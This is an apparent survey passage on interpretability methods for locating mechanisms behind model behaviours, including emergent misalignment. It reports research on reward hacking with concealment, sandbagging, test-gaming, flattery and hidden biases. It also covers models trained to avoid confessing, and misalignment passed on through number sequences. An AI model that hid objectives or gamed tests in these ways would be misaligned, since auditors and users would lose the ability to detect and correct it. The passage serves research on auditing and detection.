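These directions probably draw on something present before the fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning how well aligned its answers to that question would be afterwards. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens those that would give it. Since these characters have other bad habits too, the model's behaviour changes far more than fitting the fine-tuning data requires.

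The evidence doesn't support a single direction for misalignment. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal actions but didn't increase its factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase them. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice also misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature produced a pattern of misbehavior that matched any of theirs.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, covers features that became less active after the fine-tuning. One is strongly active where the assistant's reply begins. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. But suppressing features of this kind in the original model did little to make it misaligned, so losing them can't be the whole cause of the trait.

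In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering the model with a direction for honesty then raised its score on an honesty test above its level before the fine-tuning. But the rate of misaligned answers fell only to 24.2% with one steering method and 20.8% with another, so most of what the model had learned from the advice was something other than a lack of honesty.

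Comparing models before and after fine-tuning also made the search unusually easy. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out that they already knew what the bad behaviour was, had prompts that brought it out, and had fine-tuned the model only briefly. They would have much less information to guide a search for a habit that developed gradually over a model's whole training.

### From a direction to components and weights

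Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the components that produce activity along a misalignment direction. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each copy, they computed a direction from the difference between misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts. They then patched single attention heads from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far each one moved the activity at layer 23 towards this direction. Because they measured a direction, they didn't have to reduce misalignment to the choice of one token.

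Out of 368 heads, the top five in each copy included the same three. To test the heads' effect on behaviour, the researchers had the fine-tuned models write answers while the five selected heads received the outputs they would have had in the original model. They compared this with replacing random heads from the same layers:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
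|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This is good evidence that a few heads matter a great deal for a broad trait, at least in one small model on the nine prompts tested. The result is rough, but it is a better one for circuit search than Kumar and colleagues got with the Python default. However, patching the five heads into the original model produced only about a fifth of the full shift towards the medical direction, and about half for the other two. The rest must come from other heads or from the MLP blocks, which the researchers didn't search.

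The result also doesn't isolate the weight changes responsible, as Haseeb and Tahir note. Fine-tuning can change a head's output by changing the head's own weights or by changing earlier layers that supply its input, and replacing the output removes the effect of both. Many small changes in earlier layers could all affect the answer through the same five heads.

Researchers can force a trait into a small set of weights if they restrict what fine-tuning may change. A common method, *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction to it:

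W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

B and A are two thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and r, the *rank*, limits how complicated the correction can be. Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that an adapter of rank 1 in a single weight matrix is enough for emergent misalignment. In that case, B is a single column b and A a single row a, so for any input x the correction adds

α b (a · x)

The adapter changes the model at only one place, and its correction there is always a multiple of the same vector b. The researchers built in this restriction before training. Their experiment shows that such a small change is enough to produce the trait, which is surprising, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce the trait the same way.

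### Traits passed on through numbers

A model can also acquire a trait from data that never mention it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) took a "teacher" model that preferred owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student came to prefer owls too. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The effect appeared when both came from the same base model, so the numbers probably don't contain a code for owls that would work on any model. According to a Nature Asia summary of the published version (2026), the mechanism was unclear and most of the traits were simple, such as favourite animals and trees.

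Someone who read the training data would have no reason to expect the student to like owls. The preference seems to come with small changes in how likely the student is to write particular digits. If so, some of the same weights affect both the digits and the preference, and Ramsey, Stich and Garon described this kind of sharing in their small network.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the mechanism is much more compact than this might suggest, at least in open models. They had a teacher model write 10,000 number sequences while instructed to love an animal, fine-tuned a student model on the sequences without the instruction, and counted how often the student's answers mentioned the animal. The effect depended heavily on the rank of the LoRA adapter. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answers mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time before fine-tuning.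 Afterwards, the rate was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when fine-tuning could change all the weights.

The student's preference for wolves also depended on the *system prompt*, a short text placed before the conversation. Qwen's default prompt says that the model is Qwen. When the researchers fine-tuned a student with a system prompt saying that it was ChatGPT, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt but in only 0.9% under the default one. A researcher who tested this student only with the default prompt would have found no preference for wolves, and so no behavior for a circuit search to explain.

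Nief and colleagues then took a student trained with the default prompt and switched its adapter on and off at different places while it wrote its answers. Switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen", and only in the MLP blocks of the first half of the model, recovered most of the effect. Switching it on everywhere else recovered very little. At ranks below 64, the strongest single component of the weight change produced most of the effect by itself. So in these students, the weights that produce the preference are localised, even though the students learned it from thousands of numbers with no visible connection to animals.

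Calling subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA may still go too far. Cloud and colleagues found it most reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't publish the method it uses. The localisation could also partly result from the set-up, since a low-rank adapter can make only simple changes and every training example had the same system prompt. In ordinary training, every weight can change and the surrounding text varies, so there is no obvious reason for a habit to become tied to one word. None of the experiments with persona vectors, emergent misalignment or subliminal learning located the weights behind a habit learned that way.

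## How to tell that a search has missed something

When a search finds no circuit for a habit, the model may have no small circuit for it, or the search may have overlooked one. A search that finds a circuit may still have missed most of the mechanism. Researchers can check in several ways, but each check detects only some kinds of omission.

### What remains outside the circuit

One check is to see how much of the behaviour a circuit recovers as it grows. In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. They plot faithfulness f against the share of edges k, and measure the area between this curve and the line f = 1:

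distance = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

If a few edges produce all of the behavior, the curve rises to 1 almost at once and the distance is close to 0. For the 1,000 equal components, f(k) = k and the distance is 0.5. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75 in the benchmark. With the circuit sizes that Mueller and colleagues used, a circuit scores 0.75 if it recovers nothing even when it contains half of the edges.

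In Llama-3.1 8B, the best methods scored 0.01 or less on arithmetic and on indirect objects, where lower is better, but 0.18 on difficult school science questions. The mechanism behind the science answers might be more widely spread, or the methods might have ranked its edges badly, and the curve can't show which. A good score also doesn't show what the edges do, so the near-perfect result on arithmetic could come from a clean procedure or from a bag of heuristics.

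Redundancy can make the curve look better than it should. In the hedging example, where any three of ten parts are enough, the curve reaches 1 with a circuit of only three. Researchers can detect the other seven by ablating the circuit and leaving everything else running. If the model still hedges, the circuit was not the whole mechanism.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a formal test, added two more tests, and applied all three to six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from code, so the correct circuits were known. Other researchers had found the remaining four by hand in GPT-2 small and smaller transformers.

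- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often.
- *Independence*: with the circuit ablated, the performance of the rest of the model should have no statistical connection to the full model's performance.
- *Minimality*: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
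|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeating an earlier sequence (induction) | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |

Failing the independence tests means that the rest of the model still had some information relevant to the task. But these tests are strict, and even a slight remaining connection is enough to fail. The circuits also contained unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges from the circuit for years, and about 20% from the one for indirect objects, with little effect on faithfulness.

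Ablating the circuit can also give misleading results. For both GPT-2 small tasks, replacing activity throughout the model with activity from a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing it only inside the circuit. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from ablating a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

### Random circuits as a control

A circuit that recovers 30% of a behaviour is unimpressive if a random set of components of the same size does as well. Researchers therefore draw many random sets and check how often the circuit beats them. Shi and colleagues also varied the size of the random circuits, which makes the test more informative. The published circuits for indirect objects and years were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, presumably because the random circuits nearly always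 lacked some edge that the task needed.

The comparison would come out differently for a distributed mechanism. A random half of a model's components has about a 95% chance of including at least three of the ten hedging parts, so nearly all such sets would reproduce the habit as well as the circuit the search returned. For the 1,000 equal components, a search limited to 50 would do no better than a random 50, since both recover 5%. Someone who looked only at whether the circuit beat the random sets would report that there was no circuit. But random sets would recover almost nothing if a few components elsewhere produced all of the behavior, so a steady 5% suggests that the mechanism is spread out. It therefore makes sense to report the random sets' own scores as well as whether the circuit beat them.

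Researchers who run many comparisons also have to correct for chance findings. Kumar and colleagues compared each circuit for the Python default with 30 random sets of the same size, in 15 combinations of model and language. If none of the circuits were real and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/15 = 0.0033. Kumar and colleagues used the less strict *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with 0.05 × i/15. This keeps the expected share of false positives among the accepted results to about 5%.

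A stricter threshold produces fewer false discoveries but more misses. That is reasonable for someone claiming to have found a circuit, but not for someone trying to show that a model has no dangerous mechanism. Outperforming random sets of components is also a low standard, since most components contribute nothing to a particular behaviour.

### Predicting new cases

A written rule makes predictions about prompts other than those used to find it. The informative prompts are those where the rule gives a wrong answer or none. Where it gives the correct answer, so would any other account of a model that succeeds at the task. The prompts in which Nainani and colleagues repeated both names were such a test, and the three-step rule failed it. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite another 2024 study, by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, in which the published indirect object circuit failed systematically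 on some harmless inputs.

A model's mistakes are especially useful for testing a claim about how it works. Suppose a researcher claims that a model adds column by column and carries. A lost carry turns 17 + 25 into 32, so many of the model's errors should be off by exactly 10 or 100. If the model instead combines heuristics, its errors should be numbers that fit most of the same heuristics as the correct answer, such as 252 or 259 when the answer is 254. The researcher can write down both predictions, collect a few hundred wrong answers and count how many fit each.

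Mueller and colleagues tested the carrying rule by searching for directions in the model's activity that hold the carry from the units column. While the model computed 17 + 25, they replaced the activity along these directions with the activity from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the directions hold the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. They trained the directions to make such predictions succeed, but the best method overall still produced the predicted answer only 35% of the time in Gemma-2 2B's best layer and 65% in Llama-3.1 8B's. The same method did much better with a rule for multiple-choice questions, in which the model first finds the position of the right choice and then looks up its letter. In Llama's best layers, the predictions were correct 84% of the time for the position and 99% for the letter.

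The low scores suggest that the carrying rule is at best part of how these models add. But the models might represent the carry in a form that a set of directions in one layer can't capture. The experiment also left out problems that the models got wrong, so it didn't test what the rule implies about errors.

Testing a description's predictions is a good way to find out that it is wrong, but a rule can predict a model's answers without matching its mechanism, because different procedures can give the same answers. A claim about a tendency is harder to test because it predicts only how often something happens, so one cautious answer neither confirms nor refutes a tendency to hedge.

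### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far mostly check whether a circuit contains the right parts. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 method from Redwood Research, also tests researchers' claims about what each part does. Its central idea is that an explanation implies which activations researchers can swap without changing the model's behaviour. Miller and colleagues give the example of a component that is said to detect whether a number is even. If the claim is right, replacing the component's activity on one even number with its activity on another should make no difference.

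For example, a neuron in layer 31 of Llama3-8B helps with 162 + 92 = 254. Suppose a researcher labels it "results between 240 and 270". If the label is complete, a swap with 200 + 62 = 262 shouldn't hurt the model's performance. But the neuron also responds to results with a 5 in the tens place, which 262 lacks. If that matters, the model will do worse after the swap, and the researcher will know that the label is incomplete.

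*Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the model, inside and outside the proposed circuit. Connections outside the circuit receive activity from random inputs, while those inside receive activity from inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. This scrambles anything the explanation leaves out, which should lower the score. Redwood Research tried the method on a small language model that repeats earlier sequences and on a model that checks whether parentheses balance.

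Causal scrubbing can't distinguish between internal steps that carry the same information. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) gives an example where a component holds 1/x but is explained as holding x. Any two inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x, so the permitted swaps change nothing and the wrong explanation gets a perfect score. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks scrubbing as the most permissive of three such methods. The two stricter ones are *locally consistent abstractions*, which compare the model and the explanation one step after each intervention, and full causal abstraction. Scrubbing is also slow because, as Conmy and colleagues explain, it follows every path through the explanation separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially as the explanation branches.

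Scrubbing can also miss constant tendencies. If a habit of hedging is equally active on every prompt, the swaps leave it in place, so an explanation that omits the habit scores as well as one that includes it.

### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test, which uses an explanation of a model to prove a minimum for the model's accuracy. The proof sets everything the explanation doesn't cover to the values that would lower accuracy most. This includes any constant tendency that could lower accuracy.

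They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The explanation is simple. The head attends more to larger numbers, giving each number roughly 3.4 times as much attention as the one below it, and copies what it attends to. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. A *brute-force proof* of this figure runs the model on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Proofs that use the explanation are much shorter but guarantee less:

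| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Uses the separate paths through the model | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Uses more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The last proof is about 67 million times shorter than brute force. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as appealing because it measures accuracy and simplicity together, since a better explanation should give a tighter guarantee or a shorter proof.

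The guarantee is far below the real accuracy partly because small errors add up. Gross and colleagues found parts of the models' computation that looked like noise, and a proof has to allow for such errors combining in the worst possible way. Suppose 1,000 components each change a logit by up to 0.001. If the changes are independent, they will typically add up to about √1,000 × 0.001 = 0.03, but the proof must allow for a total of 1. Compact proofs are therefore unusually sensitive to effects that are spread thinly over a model. But they are equally sensitive to noise, so a researcher can't tell from a weak guarantee whether the explanation has missed a mechanism.

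Later work has tried to produce such proofs automatically. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) starts from *crosscoders*, which are sparse autoencoders that describe several layers with one shared set of features. The guaranteed error after layer l has the form

errorₗ ≤ K × errorₗ₋₁ + new error in layer l

where K is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If K were 2 in each of twelve layers, an error at the start could grow 4,096-fold. For a whole model, the resulting guarantee is empty, though it isn't for a single MLP layer.

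Part of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron, and a list of features doesn't explain how they combine. In a small story-writing model, the strongest feature at a neuron on average supplied only 30% of the total input from features. A training penalty raised this share to 80%, but the reconstruction error also rose by about a fifth. The paper treats the remaining interactions as a measure of what circuits still have to explain.

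*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies formal verification to interpretable networks that replace parts of a language model. In experiments mainly on GPT-2, it finds a substantial gap between replacement and original in every layer. Training the replacements with verification in mind reduced the gap by about 90%. Such proofs can show that an explanation is good enough, but only by the measure of performance they use, so a proof about accuracy on sums doesn't show whether the explanation accounts for flattery.

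### Planting a known circuit

Researchers can also test a search method by running it on a model they built to have a known mechanism. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers for this purpose. Of these, 85 are based on short programs, such as one that reverses a list, and the other is based on a simplified version of the indirect object circuit.

They first decide which heads and MLP blocks should carry out each step of a program. During training, they replace the activity of one of these parts with its activity on another input, and penalise the model unless its output changes as the program's would. They also replace the activity of parts that have no assigned step, and penalise any change in the output. Without this second penalty, parts outside the planned circuit sometimes ended up with large effects. Models trained with both penalties follow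 the planned circuit closely, and their weights still look ordinary.

MIB includes one model with a planted circuit, which performs the indirect object task. Mueller and colleagues scored each search method by the chance that it ranks a random edge from the planted circuit above a random edge from outside it. Guessing would score about 0.5. The best method scored 0.81, but exact patching of edges scored 0.28, so methods can do badly even when the circuit is clean. Geng and colleagues also used InterpBench models, and found altered circuits that scored higher on faithfulness than the planted ones.

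But neither benchmark plants a distributed or tacit mechanism. The rest of MIB uses ordinary language models whose full mechanisms nobody knows, and every InterpBench model follows a written procedure whose steps are assigned to particular components. The second training penalty removes the kind of stray computation that a search for clean circuits might miss. A method could therefore score perfectly on InterpBench and still miss every mechanism that is spread across many components.

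Competition on these benchmarks might encourage such misses. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that successful entries in a contest based on MIB combined several search methods or filtered out components whose contributions were unstable. Filtering removes noise, but it could also remove components that matter only on rare prompts or that share a function with many others.

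A benchmark for distributed mechanisms seems feasible. Researchers could choose a direction that changes a model's behaviour and alter 1,000 components so that each writes a thousandth of it. They would then know where the mechanism is, and could vary the number of components from one to thousands to see when each search method fails. The scoring would also need to change. When all 1,000 components matter equally, a method should pass if it reports that the mechanism is spread out and fail if it lists the top 50.

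### Planting a tendency

In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its answers are scored, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams identified it. In another game that year, Taylor and colleagues found that ordinary access to the models wasn't enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

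Human teams are scarce, and nobody can play the same game twice. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore used an AI investigator and 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers at one AI company. The models differ in how they acquired the behaviour and in how they learned to hide it:

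- *Source of the behaviour*: conversations that demonstrate it, or documents that describe it.
- *Training against confession*: examples of answers that reveal nothing, or a stronger method that also penalises confessions.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any described the hidden behaviour. Each combination of target and tool had 16 runs.

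| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

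Five of the tools used the model's internal activity: sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, a method for reading likely next words from a middle layer, and a second model trained to describe activations in words. Their average effect depended on how the target had learned its behaviour:

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of adding an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
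| Documents | Examples only | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Examples only | about 0 |
| Documents | Stronger method | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger method | −3.8 points |

An extra tool can make the investigator do worse by giving it false leads to spend time on. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. In other cases the tool found a clue that the investigator didn't understand. One target wrote programs that passed only the expected tests. Its autoencoder features concerned the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code.

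Internal tools helped with some behaviours. For one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, ordinary chat succeeded in 1 of 16 runs, autoencoder features raised this to 8, and descriptions of activations raised it to 14. But supplying the start of the answer with generated prompts succeeded in 15 runs without access to the model's internals. For the model that praised one company's researchers, none of the internal tools helped.

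The comparison isn't entirely fair to internal methods. The three best tools used another model to write varied prompts, whereas the autoencoder and the two tools for reading activations used 50 generic prompts. A behaviour that appears only with certain users may have been inactive on all 50. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that a stronger investigator might also make better use of internal evidence.

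None of the tools was a circuit search, so AuditBench doesn't measure how often one would miss these behaviours. Researchers could try one on its 56 models, whose tendencies are known, but the answer key covers only each model's behaviour, not the components responsible. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that brief training on one behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. Their planted behaviours may therefore be easier to find than habits that develop gradually. A tool that misses the planted behaviours probably has little chance of finding gradual habits, but finding the planted ones is weaker evidence that it would succeed with gradual habits.

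### How many prompts a small effect needs

Before searching for the source of a tendency, researchers have to establish that the model has it. Suppose a neutral model would choose the first of two equally good options 50% of the time, and the model under test chooses it 52% of the time. How many answers would it take to notice? The usual formula is

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

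Here p₀ is the neutral rate and p₁ the real one. The number 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 sets the test's *power*, its chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. With p₀ = 0.50 and p₁ = 0.52,

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.4996) / 0.02]² ≈ 4,900

With 100 prompts, the smallest shift that the test would detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 × 0.5/√100, or 14 percentage points. A model that chose the first option 60% of the time would pass as neutral about half the time. Detecting the shift of 0.05 in log-odds from the earlier example, which raises a 50% chance of a caveat to 51.2%, takes about 12,600 prompts. If the neutral rate also has to be estimated from a sample, such as another model's answers, detecting the two-point difference takes about 9,800 prompts per model.

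Researchers can often measure an ablation's effect more precisely by reading the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. For example, they can compare the probability of a caveat on the same prompts before and after the ablation, which leaves only the variation between prompts. This works when a single token or phrase marks the behaviour, but it is much harder for a trait that appears over a whole conversation.

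Low power matters most when a test counts finding no difference as success. A circuit passes Shi and colleagues' independence test if the test detects no connection between the rest of the model and the full model's performance. With too few prompts, a circuit could pass even if much of the mechanism lies outside it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often this happens. Bayat Makou and colleagues followed better practice in their study of rare and common words. They reported, along with their negative result, that their test had 80% power only for accuracy advantages of at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

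### Reporting that no circuit was found

When Kumar and colleagues let their search keep more components, the Python default looked localised in more settings. "No circuit found" therefore means little unless the researchers also state what would have counted as one. Their report should include:

- *The unit.* Researchers should say whether they searched heads and MLP blocks, neurons or features, and whether they treated token positions separately.
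- *The size limit.* If the search could keep only 12 components, the report should say that no circuit of up to 12 passed, and how much of the behaviour the best one recovered.
- *The prompts.* This includes their number, how researchers wrote or selected them, and the corrupted version of each.
- *The type of ablation.* *The Hydra Effect* considers resampling probably the most principled choice, because every replacement value occurs naturally in the model. But it leaves in place whatever the prompts share.
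- *The smallest detectable effect.* The number of prompts determines this for a single comparison. For a whole search, researchers can plant effects of decreasing size in the same model, spread each over one, ten or a hundred components, and report the weakest that the search still finds.

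## Methods that look for distributed structure

A search over heads and MLP blocks may find nothing if the model's mechanisms don't line up with those components. Some methods therefore don't assume that each mechanism occupies a few heads or blocks. Distributed alignment search looks for a variable in any subspace of a layer's activations. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into components that needn't match heads or blocks, and sparse training changes the model so that its mechanisms become more compact.

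### Searching for a stated variable

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Roughly, the network implements it if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network. The matching part doesn't have to be a head or a neuron. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which looks for the matching part among all the directions in a layer.

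One of their test tasks gives a small network four objects. The network should output "yes" if the first two objects are equal and so are the last two, or if neither pair is equal. One possible algorithm works out whether the first pair is equal, does the same for the second pair, and compares the two results. DAS can test whether the network has a variable for the first pair:

1. The researchers choose two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. Suppose the base has an equal first pair and an unequal second pair, so the right answer is "no". In the source, the first pair is unequal.
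2. They run the algorithm on the base but give the first-pair variable its value from the source. Both pairs now count as unequal, so the algorithm's answer becomes "yes".
3. They run the network on both inputs and record the activations at one layer.
4. They replace the base's activity along k directions with the source's activity and let the network finish.
5. They repeat this for many pairs of inputs, while gradient descent adjusts the directions until the network's answers match the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.

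The replacement in step 4 is

h_new = h_base + VᵀV (h_source − h_base)

The rows of V are k perpendicular directions of length 1, and multiplying by VᵀV keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them. Finding V means rotating the axes of the activation space until k of them hold the variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis. In the original version, researchers must try different values of k by hand. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues developed a version that learns k along with the directions and used it on the language model Alpaca.

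The score, called *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of new base and source pairs on which the altered network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Mueller and colleagues used the same kind of swap in their test of the carry in addition.

DAS reduces the risk of missing a variable that is spread over many parts. If 1,000 components each write a thousandth of the same vector, DAS could find the vector in a later layer and replace all of it at once. But it wouldn't show which components wrote the vector, so it would locate the variable without explaining how the model computes it.

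A description can get a perfect score and still be wrong. Geiger and colleagues got perfect scores for equality and for lexical entailment, where one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". When they looked more closely, they could break the entailment variable down into representations of the individual words, but the equality variable didn't break down this way.

The main limitation is that researchers have to think of the variable first, and their algorithm has to predict what each swap will do. A hypothesis like "the model tends to hedge" doesn't predict the next token on any particular prompt. And if the tendency is equally strong on the base and source prompts, swapping it changes nothing.

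### The triviality objection

Rotations work only if the variable lies along some set of directions. A model might store a variable in a more complicated form, and finding it may require a more flexible map from activations to variables. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on the map, almost any network counts as implementing almost any algorithm for the same task.

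The theorem makes five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. The network must solve the task and have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. No two inputs may produce the same activations at any layer, and every layer must have some activations that lead to each possible output. Under these assumptions, a sufficiently complicated map can work roughly like a lookup table. It can identify the inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and produce activations that make the network give that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

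Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on the indirect object task, using an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The largest Pythia model they tested, with 410 million parameters, begins to do the task at about training step 3,000. But their most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every step, even when the model's weights were still random. A random network can't do the task, so it is hard to see how it could be using the algorithm. This result goes further than the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

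*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem but still defends causal abstraction. On this view, a complicated map shows that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because researchers can use the map to control the network's answers. But the algorithm is a good explanation only if it also predicts what happens on new inputs. For example, if a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces because they have a general idea of sameness, they should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down.

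This requirement appears to exclude some of the trivial maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored poorly. The near-perfect scores came from new sentences with familiar names, so testing on new prompts isn't enough if they closely resemble the old ones. The defence also includes the claim that Sutter and colleagues found the maps strikingly difficult to learn. But that was true of only one of their three algorithms for the equality task. Every kind of map scored around 50% on that algorithm.

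Another reply is to allow only linear maps, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's score rose roughly as the model's ability did, as we would expect if the map were detecting something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify the inference formally. The linear map's score was also sometimes higher than the model's score on the task.

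In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that linear maps can also be misleading. They imagine researchers testing the absurd claim that a model produces "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman". One direction in the model differs between men and women but doesn't affect the verb, and another controls whether the verb is singular or plural. DAS can link the two by using a direction halfway between them.

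Suppose activity along the gender direction is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and activity along the number direction is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. Both subjects are singular, so their activity differs only along the gender direction, by 6. Patching the halfway direction from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence adds half of this difference, 3, along both the gender and number directions. The number activity rises from −1 to 2, and the model continues with "are". Gender then appears to control the verb, although the model never connects the two in normal use.

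*Parasite Features* reports such links in trained models, in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The maps were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion involving a direction that is inactive on normal inputs. The newer kind uses a direction that is active on normal inputs, so checking for unusual activity might not expose it.

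A sensible control is to run DAS on a variable that the model almost certainly doesn't use, such as gender for choosing between "is" and "are". If it scores about as well as the variable in the researchers' proposed algorithm, a high score is little evidence for that algorithm. They could also run the search on a copy of the model with random weights. Neither control would reveal a variable that nobody thought to test.

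### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition doesn't require researchers to state a variable. It divides the model's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, optimizing for only a few parts to be necessary on each input. Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025, but it required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needed less compute, was less sensitive, and better recovered the known mechanisms of toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) used a third version, VPD, to decompose a small language model.

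VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a *subcomponent*, which reads the activity along one direction v and writes a multiple of u. Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't reproduce. The sum can have more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate mechanisms that share neurons.

A second network gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by some number m between g and 1. It can therefore ablate a subcomponent of importance 0 completely or partly, but it has to leave one of importance 1 alone. The full training objective is a weighted sum of five losses:

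- *Random reconstruction*: how much the model's output changes when the values of m are random.
- *Adversarial reconstruction*: how much the output changes when an optimiser chooses the values of m to do as much damage as it can.
- *Importance*: the total importance of all subcomponents, which keeps the number needed at each position small.
- *Frequency*: an extra penalty on subcomponents that are important at many positions, which encourages the method to separate unrelated computations.
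- *Remainder*: the squared size of Δ.

The reconstruction losses penalize changes in the output under many different combinations of ablations. Suppose part A adds 1 to a logit and part B subtracts 1. Ablating both leaves the logit unchanged, so a method that only removed all the unimportant parts together could discard both. VPD also ablates A without B, which changes the output, so it has to count both as important. This should help it detect the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues describe, and also many small contributions that look unimportant one at a time, because VPD ablates them together.

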